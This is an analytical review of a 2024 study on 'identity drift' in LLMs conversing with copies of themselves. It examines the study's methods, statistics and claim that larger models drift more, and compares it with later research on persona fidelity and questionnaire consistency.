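# Identity Drift and Model Size in Long LLM Conversations (Choi et al. 2024)

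## How the experiment measured identity drift

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change how they answer as a conversation goes on. *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (2024), by Choi, Hong and two colleagues at Chung-Ang University in Seoul, calls this change identity drift. The researchers had each of nine models hold long personal conversations with a copy of itself and fill in psychological questionnaires along the way. They reported that larger models drifted more, that differences between developers' models existed but mattered no more than size, and that giving a model a character to play may not keep it steady. The finding about size comes from models without an assigned character, so it describes changes in their default answers and is not evidence that larger models abandon assigned roles.

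A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts; "8B" in a model's name means eight billion parameters. A model family is a set of models of different sizes from one developer and generation, such as LLaMA 3.1. A system prompt is an instruction that a developer or user puts before a conversation. It often assigns the model a persona, meaning a character or role, and persona fidelity is how closely the model's behaviour matches that persona. Choi and colleagues use "identity" more loosely, to mean the patterns of response and the talking style that a model shows with or without a persona. They say they do not believe LLMs have a psychological identity or consciousness.

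### Earlier work and the paper's two versions

Most of the questionnaires came from PsychoBench, a set of thirteen scales that psychologists use on people, which Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) compiled in *Who is ChatGPT?*. They ran it on five models, including GPT-4 and two sizes of LLaMA 2, with no conversation beforehand, so their scores don't show whether a model's answers stay the same after a long conversation.

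In *LLM Agents in Interaction*, Frisch and Giulianelli (2024) prompted GPT-3.5 to be either a "creative" character (extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic, open to experience) or an "analytical" one with the opposite traits. Each agent took a Big Five personality test, wrote a story, and took the test again. Some agents wrote alone, and others wrote in response to a story by an agent of the opposite type. The exchange made their language more similar. A simple classifier using word counts could tell the two groups apart with 98.5% accuracy when they wrote alone, but with only 66.15% accuracy when they had read each other's stories.

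The test answers followed a different pattern. Creative agents' scores stayed steady, while analytical agents' scores drifted towards the creative ones. But the analytical agents drifted further after writing alone than after interacting, so Frisch and Giulianelli described their answers as "inconsistent rather than as aligning" with the partner. Choi and colleagues say this work shows that GPT models tend to adopt one another's persona, which is a stronger claim than these answers support. They also note, with better support, that the exchange ran in only one direction, and they designed their own experiment around two-way conversation.

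Their paper exists in two rather different versions. The first, dated 1 December 2024, was titled *Does chat change LLM's mind?* and dealt with the "psychological states" of ten models. It had no persona condition, and size was only one of the four influences it named, along with a model's interest in its partner, its interest in the content, and its family's favourite topics. The version of 17 February 2025 introduced the present title, the language of identity, a persona test and the main claim about size. Choi and colleagues also dropped two LLaMA 3 models and added LLaMA 3.1 8B, leaving nine models. Both versions hide the link to the code for blind review, so readers have to rely on the text and tables for questions of method.

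### The conversations

The nine models in the later version are GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMA 3.1 from Meta at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, Mixtral 8x7B and 8x22B from Mistral, and Qwen2 from Alibaba at 7 and 72 billion. Choi and colleagues called a model small below 20 billion parameters, medium below 100 billion and large above that. They left the two OpenAI models out of these groups because OpenAI has not disclosed their sizes. The other seven comprise three small models, three medium ones and one large one, LLaMA 3.1 405B, so the paper's results for large models as a group come from that model alone.

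The Mixtral models are also hard to classify by size because they have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of a model's parameters for any given piece of text. Choi and colleagues sorted them by these active parameters (13 and 39 billion). By total parameters, about 141 billion, Mixtral 8x22B would count as large.

For the conversations, Choi et al. used 36 questions from a 1997 psychology experiment, reported in *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness*. Aron, Melinat and colleagues wrote the questions to make pairs of strangers feel close within 45 minutes. They start with the choice of a dinner guest, move on to friendship, family and worst memories, and end with a request for the partner's advice on a personal problem.

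The researchers used a system prompt to tell each copy of the model that it was sharing its thoughts with a partner and should reply briefly. Their software then sent the first question. One copy answered, and the other answered after seeing the question and the first copy's reply. The software sent each later question the same way, with the whole exchange so far in the history. Each copy saw its own earlier answers as assistant messages and its partner's as user messages.

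Choi and colleagues ran 20 conversations with each model. A full conversation has 72 answers, which makes 1,440 answers per model. They used a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and without some randomness the 20 conversations would have been nearly alike. In a separate test, they gave personas to the two models that had drifted most.

One question seems to have been miscopied. Aron's question 34 is about the one possession you would save from a burning house. In Choi and colleagues' list, it begins with the house but ends with the last part of question 33, which is about what you would regret not having told someone. If the models received it as printed, they had to answer a nonsensical question, though one bad question in 36 probably did little harm.

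### From transcript to score

The software gave the questionnaires after questions 12, 24 and 36, which Choi and colleagues call snapshots. They used the thirteen PsychoBench scales and the McGill Friendship Questionnaire, for a total of fourteen questionnaires that yield 40 scores, or factors. In an appendix they give the number of questionnaires as fifteen, but they list fourteen there.

| Group | Questionnaires | Factors |
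|---|---|---|
| Personality | Big Five Inventory; Eysenck Personality Questionnaire; Dark Triad Dirty Dozen | 12 |
| Interpersonal relationships | Bem's Sex Role Inventory; Comprehensive Assessment of Basic Interests; Implicit Culture Belief; Experiences in Close Relationships; McGill Friendship Questionnaire | 17 |
| Motivation | General Self-Efficacy; Life Orientation Test; Love of Money Scale | 5 |
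| Emotion | Emotional Intelligence Scale; Wong and Law Emotional Intelligence Scale; Empathy Scale | 6 |

The friendship questionnaire is the only one about the agent's conversation partner. Its six factors measure how far the agent regards the other agent as, for instance, helpful, loyal or good company. The other questionnaires' 34 factors cover the agent itself, its interests or its relationships in general.

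One example of a score is attachment anxiety, a person's worry about becoming estranged from a partner. It is one of the two factors in the Experiences in Close Relationships questionnaire. The PsychoBench version measures it with 18 statements, each answered from 1 to 7, and the score is the average answer. At each snapshot, the software pasted the conversation so far into a new prompt, told the model that its name was "assistant", and asked it to answer with that conversation in mind. It repeated each questionnaire ten times at temperature 0, a setting at which the model picks the most likely next word. Twenty conversations with two agents each and ten repeats give 400 rows per model, and each row holds three anxiety scores, one per snapshot.

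Choi and colleagues then ran a Friedman test, which works on ranks. It orders the three scores within each row from lowest to highest and adds up the ranks for each snapshot. If the conversation made no difference, the three totals should come out about equal. The further apart they lie, the larger the test statistic, χ², and with three snapshots a value above 5.99 counts as significant at the 5% level. The tables have a column labelled "Q" for the result, but the numbers in it behave like Kendall's W, an effect size that runs from 0 (no consistent order) to 1 (every row in the same order). For *n* rows and three snapshots,

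W = χ² / 2*n*.

For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the value for attachment anxiety is 0.006. With 400 rows, that gives a χ² of 4.8, below the threshold of 5.99, so the factor counts as retained. For LLaMA 3.1 405B, the value is 0.124 and χ² is about 99. This exceeds the threshold, so the snapshots are then compared in pairs. These tests showed no significant difference between the first and second snapshots but a significant fall by the third, so the factor counts as changed.

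The significance marks in the tables are also consistent with 400 rows. Without personas, factors are marked significant from a W of about 0.0075, which is 5.99 divided by 800. The tests therefore seem to have treated ten readings of one transcript as ten independent observations, which they are not. The two agents in a conversation are not independent of each other either. For this reason, Aron and colleagues used the pair as the unit of analysis when they studied human pairs, and called the choice conservative.

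For attachment anxiety in the 405B model, a W of 0.124 would give a χ² of 9.9 on 40 rows, one per agent, and the factor would still count as changed. On 20 rows, one per conversation, the same W would give a χ² of 5.0, and the factor would count as retained. This comparison is only a rough guide because averaging over the repeats might raise W. Many of the reported changes are based on much smaller W values than 0.124.

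The tables give little idea of how far the scores moved. Choi and colleagues describe the pairwise columns as score differences, but one entry for attachment anxiety in the 405B model is −11.05, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 7. These entries must be test statistics. In the no-persona tables, actual points seem to appear only in the row for GPT-4o's masculinity score, where the researchers used an analysis of variance (ANOVA, a test that compares averages) instead of the Friedman test. That score rose by 0.05 between the first and second snapshots and by another 0.02 by the third. The overall test was highly significant, although the total shift was just 0.07 on a seven-point scale. Two column labels also seem to be swapped, because this row lists the total of 0.07 under "second to third" and the 0.02 under "first to third".

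In addition to the questionnaires, Choi and colleagues analysed the transcripts with BERTopic, a program that groups texts of similar meaning and lists the words typical of each group. They ran it separately for each size group and each family, kept the ten most representative topics per run, and matched these to the 36 questions. Since every agent had answered the same questions, many of the topics just repeat them. For example, a cluster around "death", "die" and "hunch" corresponds to question 7, on how you think you will die. A cluster from the small models around "digital", "exist" and "designed" is more informative, because it comes from answers in which the model spoke as an AI. The labels in this analysis separate small from medium models at 10 billion parameters instead of 20, which would move Mixtral 8x7B up a group. Because each run pooled whole conversations, the analysis can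 show how models differ in what they talk about, but not whether any of them changed between snapshots.

### What the design leaves out

Each model took its first questionnaire after question 12, when it had already answered a third of the questions, including one on its life story. The experiment therefore can't show how those answers affected its scores. A model that changed sharply during the first 12 questions and then settled would look more stable than one that changed slowly throughout. "Retained" means only that there was no detectable change after question 12. Frisch and Giulianelli did test their agents beforehand, which allowed them to find that writing a story alone was enough to change the analytical group's scores.

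Choi and colleagues present their three measurements as borrowed from Aron's team, which they mistakenly say measured people's psychological states three times within the conversation. The students in Aron's experiments filled in one questionnaire when the researchers announced the study, two weeks ahead in the first experiment, and another straight after the 45-minute conversation. The conversation questions came in three sets of twelve, with 15 minutes for each set. Aron and colleagues mention questionnaires after each segment only as an idea for later research. Adopting that idea was reasonable, and the extra measurements show when a score moved, but the LLM study has no equivalent of the attachment style scores that Aron's team collected before the conversation.

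The questionnaire prompt raises a separate problem. The model receives a transcript between a "user" and an "assistant", is told that it is the assistant, and answers for that speaker, instead of answering the questionnaire as the next turn in its conversation. A model that had taken no part in the conversation could also read two dozen warm exchanges, infer that the assistant trusts the user, and mark the friendship items high. A rising score may therefore reflect good reading of the transcript as much as any change in the model's own manner, and larger models tend to be better readers.

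The method is partly defensible because an LLM keeps no memory of a conversation outside the text in front of it. Any later questionnaire therefore requires some form of rereading, as does every ordinary reply in a long chat. Swapping transcripts between the 405B and 8B models could still separate the two explanations by showing whether the scores follow the transcript or the model reading it. Choi and colleagues report no such swap.

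The questions themselves could also affect the results. In the first of Aron's experiments, pairs who worked through the 36 questions rated their closeness at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, against 3.25 for pairs who made small talk for the same length of time. In a later experiment, leaving out the instruction to get close made no overall difference, so the questions seem to create closeness without it. Even the students' attachment style, which psychologists usually take to be fairly fixed, shifted. Their answers after the task implied a more positive view of other people than their answers before it, though Aron and colleagues thought this change might be temporary. If two copies of a model rate each other as better friends after such a conversation, that is roughly the result the procedure was designed to produce, and it is a poor guide to the effects of a long coding or customer service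 session. Choi and colleagues could have controlled for the effect of length alone by also running the models on Aron's 36 small-talk questions, which are printed in the same appendix as the intimate ones.

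## What the data show about model size

Choi and colleagues based their claim about size on how many factors each model retained, meaning those that did not change significantly over the conversation. They describe models that retained fewer factors as drifting more. The third column below gives their totals for the nine models without personas. The last two columns, recounted from the paper's detailed tables, give the number of friendship factors each model retained and its total without them.

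| Model | Size group | Retained, of 40 | Friendship factors retained, of 6 | Retained without friendship, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | small | 23 | 6 | 17 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | medium | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | large | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | small | 27 | 6 | 21 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | medium | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Qwen2 7B | small | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Qwen2 72B | medium | 16 | 0 | 16 |
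| GPT-3.5 Turbo | undisclosed | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The detailed tables closely match the published totals, with one clear error. The summary counts the 405B model's empathy score as retained, but the tables show that it changed significantly. That model's total should probably be 6.

In all three open families, the small model retained more factors than the medium one, by 17 in LLaMA, 8 in Mixtral and 4 in Qwen. This pattern is suggestive, but with only three pairs, it would have a one in eight chance of occurring even if size made no difference.

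The trend also stops at 70 billion parameters. LLaMA 3.1 405B is almost six times as large as the 70B model, but the two retained practically the same number of factors. So the evidence that larger models drift more comes from medium models drifting more than small ones.

The GPT models retained about as few factors as the two larger LLaMA models. In the first version of their paper, Choi and colleagues treated GPT-3.5 Turbo as middle-sized because they believed GPT-4o is larger. The sizes of the GPT models have not been published, so their factor counts are not evidence for or against an effect of model size.

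### Size compared with family

The paper's abstract says that models differ, but that "their effect is not stronger than parameter sizes". The medium group alone makes this doubtful, because its counts range from 6 for LLaMA 3.1 70B to 19 for Mixtral 8x22B. Someone who wanted a steadier model than LLaMA 3.1 70B would gain ten factors by switching to Qwen2 72B, which is about the same size, and only four more by going from there to Qwen2 7B.

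The averages support the claim better. Excluding the 405B model, which has no counterpart in the other families, the small models retained 23.3 factors on average and the medium ones 13.7, a gap of nearly 10. The family averages range from 14.5 for LLaMA to 23 for Mixtral, a gap of 8.5. On the full count, then, size matters at least as much as family, but six models are too few to establish that it matters more.

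Without the friendship questionnaire, the gap between small and medium models shrinks to 4 factors and falls below the spread between families, which stays at 8.5. LLaMA still drops sharply, from 17 to 6, but the Mixtral figures are 21 and 19, and in Qwen the larger model is ahead by one. Outside LLaMA, the size effect therefore comes almost entirely from the friendship questionnaire.

### Does a warmer view of the partner count as drift?

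It makes sense to set that questionnaire apart because an agent has more evidence about its partner after 36 questions than after 12. A person who rates a new acquaintance more highly after a long, friendly talk has learned something about the acquaintance, and the higher rating isn't evidence that the person's own character has changed. A model that gave the same rating throughout might be ignoring the conversation.

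The six factors also tend to change together. In LLaMA 3.1 70B their W values all lie between 0.539 and 0.565, and most models either retained all six or changed on all six. Counting the factors separately therefore counts one change of attitude six times in a total of 40, while a change on the Implicit Culture Belief questionnaire counts once.

Still, Choi and colleagues define identity as patterns of response, which would include growing warmth towards a partner. For a companion chatbot, or one that is supposed to give blunt feedback, that warmth could matter far more than a changed interest in artistic work. Warmth doesn't always grow, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's friendship scores fell. It makes sense to report the friendship scores separately, as a change in how the model regards its partner, and to use the other 34 scores to judge changes in how it describes itself.

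Among those 34, the Big Five personality factors show no clear size effect. The three LLaMA models, in order of size, retained one, four and one of the five factors. The Mixtral models retained five and three, and the Qwen models five and four. The scores that changed most were the Dark Triad traits (manipulativeness, psychopathy and narcissism) in the 70B LLaMA model and the three scores for love of money in the 405B model. Both sets of scores fell.

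### How large the changes were

Counting retained factors doesn't distinguish a barely detectable change from a large one, so the effect sizes matter. These are Kendall's W values, which the paper appears to label "Q". The labels are easy to confuse because Pingouin, one of the statistics packages the researchers list, returns W and the Friedman statistic in neighbouring columns and calls the Friedman statistic "Q".

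Average ranks make W easier to picture. If the conversation has no effect on a score, each of the three snapshots has an average rank of about 2. If the score rises at every step in every row, the average ranks are 1, 2 and 3, and W is 1. Average ranks of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 give a W of only 0.01, but with 400 rows that produces a χ² of 8, which is significant in the overall test. The 70B model's friendship scores have a W of about 0.55, which corresponds to average ranks of roughly 1.3, 2.0 and 2.7, a strong and consistent rise.

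Averaged over all 40 factors, Kendall's W is about 0.015 for LLaMA 3.1 8B, 0.16 for the 70B model and 0.09 for the 405B model. *Friedman Test Effect Size (Kendall's W Value)*, a help page for the R package rstatix, classifies an effect as small from 0.1, moderate from 0.3 and large from 0.5. The friendship factors account for half of the 70B model's total W and nearly half of the 405B model's.

These tests seem to count an agent's ten repeats as independent observations, an error called pseudoreplication. In an example from *The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value*, a researcher takes three blood samples from each of ten patients. None of the patients has a significantly low cell count, but pooling the 30 samples as if they came from 30 people may give a significant result. The error is common. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found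 it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

With one row per agent, the threshold for significance would be ten times higher, at a W of about 0.075. The last column of the next table shows how many factors exceed it. This is again only a rough guide. All three columns leave out the friendship questionnaire.

| Model | No significant overall change, of 34 | Average W | Factors with W above 0.075 |
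|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 14 | 0.02 | 0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 6 | 0.09 | 14 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 3 | 0.06 | 12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 15 | 0.03 | 4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8 | 0.03 | 4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 10 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Qwen2 72B | 16 | 0.02 | 0 |

The jump from LLaMA 3.1 8B to 70B appears on every measure. The 8B model has no factor above 0.075, with or without the friendship questionnaire, while the 70B model has many. Mixtral and Qwen show no comparable jump. In Qwen2 72B, only the six friendship factors pass the higher threshold.

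The first column uses a stricter counting rule, and its pattern is less clear. The paper's totals fit a rule that counts a factor as retained when no pair of snapshots differs significantly, even if the overall test found a change. Of the 19 factors counted as retained for Mixtral 8x22B in those totals, 11 had a significant overall test. One of them, psychoticism, had a χ² of about 34.

If a factor counts as retained only when the overall test finds no change, the 405B model drifts somewhat more than the 70B model, and Mixtral's size effect returns, with the larger model retaining 8 factors and the smaller one 15. In Qwen, the larger model retains six more factors than the smaller one, and it still retains 16 to the smaller model's 15 if the friendship questionnaire is included. The data therefore don't rule out a size effect outside LLaMA, but Mixtral's result depends on the counting rule,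 and Qwen's self-descriptions don't support a size effect under either rule.

A retained factor also doesn't prove that a model stayed the same, because the Friedman test detects only shifts in a shared direction. If half of a model's agents became more optimistic and the other half became less optimistic by the same amount, the ranks would cancel out and W would be close to zero, even though every agent had changed. For a user in one long conversation, that change would still be drift. To show stability, the researchers would need to decide how large a shift matters, in points on each scale, and then show that individual agents' shifts stay below it. The published tables are not detailed enough to show this.

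### Invented lives and other explanations

Choi and colleagues attribute the size effect to larger models inventing a life story to answer the personal questions, then treating it as fact in later answers, which shapes how they describe themselves. Small models more often reply that they are an AI, so they have no invented past to build on.

The medium models and the 405B model were plainly talking about lives they had not lived. Typical words in the medium models' topics include "childhood", "family" and "mother", and those in the 405B model's topics include "embarrassing", "memory" and "painful". Two of the small models' ten main topics consist of answers given as an AI.

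The researchers also cite pronouns as evidence, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Among the typical words of the ten main topics, forms such as "ive", "im" and "youre" appear 0 times for the small models, twice for the medium ones and 8 times for the large one. The researchers removed stop-words, the very common words that this kind of analysis usually discards, and these normally include "I" and "my". The forms they counted seem to be contractions that escaped removal because they had lost their apostrophes. The count may therefore partly reflect an informal style, since it would include the pronoun in "I've" but not in "I have". Also, one of the two medium-model forms is "shes", in a topic about mothers.

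The larger gap is that Choi and colleagues don't report testing whether scores moved most in the conversations where the model invented more details about its life, although their 20 transcripts per model would allow a first look. The pattern of changes also doesn't particularly suggest a model gradually taking on a made-up character. That would probably show in the Big Five, yet LLaMA 3.1 70B, which drifted as much as any open model, retained four of those five factors. Four of the five changed in the 405B model, but none had a W above 0.05.

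Refusals could also make small models look steadier than they are. A model that keeps identifying itself as an AI may give the same neutral answers to a questionnaire regardless of the conversation. In the first version of the paper, only LLaMA 3 8B and Qwen2 7B had refusals among their main topics, and refusals made up six of Qwen2 7B's ten. Qwen2 7B's flat scores on several questionnaires may reflect consistent refusals, which would not help someone who wants a chatbot to hold a character. But Mixtral 8x7B retained more factors than any other model, and its main topics in that version were mortality, personal growth and the perfect day, not refusals. This is evidence against both refusals as a general explanation for stability and the idea that small models are stable because they call themselves AI.

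Greater sensitivity to context fits the details better. After these warm conversations, a model that is more sensitive to context would rate its partner more highly and describe itself as less manipulative, and these are among the largest changes in the LLaMA 70B and 405B models. Choi and colleagues explained the fall in love of money similarly in the first version of their paper. The agents rarely answered the 36 questions in terms of money, so money mattered less in their later answers.

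This account overlaps with the researchers' own explanation, since treating an invented childhood as fact is one way of using the context. If invented lives cause the size effect, giving a small model and a large one the same fixed biography at the start should remove much of the difference between them, whereas if sensitivity to context is the cause, the larger model should still shift more as the conversation goes on. Neither explanation accounts for the 405B model's friendship scores, which moved less consistently than the 70B model's, with W values of 0.21 to 0.30 against about 0.55. The 405B model may have rated its partner so highly at the first snapshot that its scores had little room to rise.

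## Later tests of whether size makes models less stable

Researchers who test model stability measure at least three things, and a larger model can do better on one and worse on another. Choi and colleagues measured how models with no assigned persona change over a conversation. Other studies measure the loss of persona fidelity. For example, a model told to play a vampire may sound like one at first and like an ordinary assistant fifty questions later. Still others measure scatter, which is how much a model's answers vary when it retakes the same questionnaire, often with the questions in a new order.

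Scatter affects the other two measurements because it determines how large a change must be to distinguish it from noise. If a model's extraversion score rises from 3.0 to 3.4 during a conversation, but reshuffling the questions can move it by 0.5, the rise may be noise. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) applies this rule to agents that switch to a new underlying model, counting a difference as drift only if it exceeds the variation between repeat runs of the same setup.

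A search of recent preprints found no direct replication of Choi and colleagues' experiment. Later studies used different questions and measures, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether size makes models less stable.

### Loss of an assigned persona

The clearest later result on size concerns assigned personas and favours larger models. *Persistent Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested a small and a large model from each of three families: Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (4 and 30 billion) and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron (8 and 49 billion). It also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose size Google has not disclosed. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and went through the same dialogues with no persona.

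The dialogues ran to 102 rounds. In some, the user interviewed the character, asking, for example, where it grew up. In others, the user made ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread or a travel plan for Lyon. The researchers fixed the user's messages in advance, so every model received the same ones. They cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from no dialogue to all of it, and placed each piece before the same test questions. This showed how a model's answer to a question depended on how much dialogue came before it.

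A second LLM scored most of the answers. One of the researchers checked 250 of its ratings and found substantial agreement overall (a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), but only moderate agreement on questions about the character's life and expertise (0.44).

Persona fidelity fell in both kinds of dialogue. With ordinary requests it was significantly lower by round 7 and never recovered, while in the interviews it became significantly lower only near the end. The models' Big Five scores moved away from the character's and towards the scores they had with no persona, so the models were returning to their default manner. This happened even though every dialogue fitted within their context windows (the amount of text they can take in at once).

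Luz de Araujo and colleagues calculated how much each measure changed from the first round to the last. They then estimated the effect of size with a mixed-effects regression that allowed each combination of persona and model family its own starting level.

| Measure | Size coefficient | 95% interval | Larger models, over the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fidelity of dialogue answers | 13.76 | 5.37 to 22.15 | lose less |
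| Error in the character's Big Five scores | −4.61 | −8.56 to −0.65 | add less error |
| Quality of persona-specific answers | 17.90 | 12.86 to 22.95 | lose less |
| Quality of general answers | −4.20 | −7.70 to −0.72 | gain less |
| Following exact format rules | 0.98 | −0.13 to 2.09 | no clear difference |
| Refusal of unsafe requests | −8.75 | −13.57 to −3.93 | increase less |
| Refusal of safe requests | −2.73 | −7.54 to 2.08 | no clear difference |

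Larger models did better in the first three rows, which cover persona fidelity. The results for general answers and unsafe requests are harder to interpret. Playing a character made models worse at both, so they tended to improve as the character faded. Larger models may have improved less because they kept more of the character, but they also had less to regain, because playing a character had harmed their performance less.

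The size of the coefficients is also hard to interpret. The paper gives no units for them, and the regression uses three size groups instead of parameter counts: the small model in each family, the large one, and Gemini. A single coefficient for three groups suggests that the researchers treated them as equal steps with Gemini at the top, although nobody outside Google knows whether it belongs there. The two Qwen models may also be in the wrong order. The 30B model is a mixture-of-experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, so it would be the smaller of the two by the rule that Choi and colleagues applied to Mixtral.

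The charts for individual models support the general finding. The larger model in a family tends to lose less, though even the largest models lose a significant amount. Eight personas per family help narrow the intervals, but only three families have both a small and a large model, the same number as in Choi et al. None of the open models exceeds 49 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't cover models as large as the 70B and 405B LLaMA models.

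This result doesn't contradict Choi and colleagues, because their size comparison involved no personas. Larger models may be more sensitive to context, which could explain both findings, since it would also help them stay in a character described in the prompt. Neither study tested this explanation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues could come close to testing it by using a regression to check whether larger models' Big Five scores moved further in the no-persona runs, but they don't report one.

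### The effect of the partner

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also object to experiments in which two LLMs talk to each other, as in Choi et al. If a model changes during such a conversation, researchers can't tell whether the cause is the conversation's length or what the partner said. Luz de Araujo and colleagues therefore used fixed user messages.

There is good evidence that a model's conversation partner affects how its replies change. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. They measured how far apart the replies were by turning each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style. Pairs of copies started out similar to other pairs but moved towards an endpoint typical of their model. They also did this when asked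 to discuss the topic without taking sides. In mixed pairs, models moved towards their partner's usual endpoint, some much more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

Ko and Geiping's result exposes a problem with the size comparison in Choi et al., although they didn't test size themselves. Each model in Choi et al. talked to a copy of itself, so a larger model could have changed more because it is more easily influenced or because its partner wrote longer and more vivid stories about its childhood. Pairing every model with the same partner would help separate these two explanations.

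Fixed messages have their own drawback, since the user never reacts to the model's replies. A real user who notices the model slipping out of character might complain or start treating it as an assistant, and either could change the rest of the conversation.

### Scatter on repeated questionnaires

Larger models also give more consistent answers when they take the same questionnaire repeatedly. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, using a framework called PERSIST. They asked models to rate 71 statements from a Big Five and a Dark Triad questionnaire on a scale of 1 to 5, presenting the statements in 250 random orders at temperature 0. For each statement, they calculated the standard deviation of a model's ratings across the 250 runs.

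Tosato and colleagues list 25 open models of 1 to 685 billion parameters in their abstract, but their size comparison covers only 23, up to LLaMA 3.1 405B. They used the DeepSeek and GPT-OSS models only in a test of step-by-step reasoning. Scatter fell significantly as size increased, but even the models above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. That is a lot of variation from reordering the questions, although a factor score would usually vary less because it averages several answers.

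Part of the improvement may come from the limits of the scale. Larger models described themselves as more agreeable and less neurotic, often beyond the normal human range. When a model rates itself near 5, its ratings have little room to vary, and Tosato and colleagues say this could reduce their scatter without making the model's behaviour steadier.

Less scatter in larger models' scores could also make Choi and colleagues' size effect look bigger than it is. An 8B and a 405B model could shift by the same amount on average while the 8B model's scores vary more between conversations. The 8B model would then have a lower Kendall's W, which measures consistency, and would probably retain more factors. This is a real possibility because PERSIST included the same three LLaMA 3.1 models. Checking it would require the raw scores from the original experiment, because the two studies administered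 their questionnaires differently.

PERSIST also tested the effect of conversation history, which here means the earlier questionnaire statements and the model's own ratings of them. Compared with asking each question separately, including this history increased scatter in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters and reduced it in the four models above that size. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for the larger models, but the test it used can't produce a value below about 0.06 from four pairs, so the researchers must have counted smaller units, such as individual questions. The finding about large models still rests on only two LLaMA 3.1 models and one each from Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.

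Even if it holds generally, larger models could still drift more. A model that rates its partner as a better friend after every long conversation has drifted by Choi and colleagues' measure, even if its ratings at each stage are almost identical from run to run.

An earlier workshop paper suggests that the benefit of size depends on the role. In *Personality at Scale*, Tosato, Lemay and colleagues (2024) also found less scatter in larger models when the prompt described a helpful assistant. This pattern did not hold for clinical personas. For a depressed character, the scatter in neuroticism was lowest at middle sizes, and for a character with schizophrenia it rose sharply at around 32 billion parameters.

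### Change without an assigned persona

Some other studies come closer to what Choi and colleagues measured. Before their paper appeared, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) tested how much the topic of a conversation affects the values a model expresses, in *Stick to your Role!*. They had 21 models from six families each talk briefly with a copy of itself about grammar, jokes, poems, history or chess, then answer a 40-item questionnaire on ten values, such as tradition, security and achievement. The researchers ranked the values after each topic and correlated the rankings, so a correlation of 1 means that the topic did not change their order.

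Without a persona, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct scored 0.84 and Qwen 72B 0.73, while the best LLaMA 2 model, the 70B chat version, scored 0.47. Mixtral 8x7B also retained the most factors in Choi and colleagues' experiment, which is some evidence that the differences between model families are not specific to one test.

The evidence on size was mixed. Stability rose with size in the Qwen family, from 0.18 at 7B to 0.73 at 72B, but the larger Qwen models had also trained on more data. The LLaMA 2 models all trained on the same amount of data, and most had low stability whatever their size. Different versions of Mistral 7B varied widely in stability despite being the same size. Kovač and colleagues noted that larger models tended to be more stable but drew no strong conclusion.

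They also tried longer conversations with some of the more stable models. With no persona, going from 3 messages to 43 made little difference to how consistent the value rankings were across topics. The models could still have drifted if their values shifted in the same way whatever the topic. When Mixtral played characters from Tolkien, the researchers ranked the characters on each value and checked whether the order was the same after different topics. In the longer conversations, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.15 as the characters came to express similar values. This resembles the return to default behaviour that Luz de Araujo and colleagues later found.

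Models of similar size can also differ in how well they follow a persona to begin with. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation*, had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters write dialogues between people with short personal profiles. On a measure that rewards lines consistent with the profile and penalises contradictions, Ministral 8B scored 0.56 with ordinary profiles, while the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models all scored about 0.39. The dialogues were short, so the scores measure persona fidelity at one point, not its loss over time.

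The most recent large comparison uses coding sessions. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, took a real 1,242-turn session between a programmer and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They copied the session at 12 points and asked 23 models questions such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like a standard assistant, which would normally say it has no favourites. They also asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of equal length. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session, so a positive gap means the session made the model sound less like a standard assistant.

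The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. Ding and colleagues found that neither a model's family nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted the gap well. They didn't test size, but their results allow a rough comparison of larger and smaller models from the same developer. The order below is by published size for Nvidia, Alibaba and Cohere, and by product tier for the other developers.

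| Developer | Models, smaller to larger | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Nemotron 30B, 49B, 120B | 0.33, 0.25, 0.83 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 80B, 235B | 0.30, 0.40 |
| Cohere | Command R7B, Command A | −0.15, 0.47 |
| Mistral | Small, Medium, Large | 0.27, 0.47, 0.50 |
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 | 0.83, 0.63, −0.05 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 | 0.65, 0.28 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Pro | 0.43, 0.38 |

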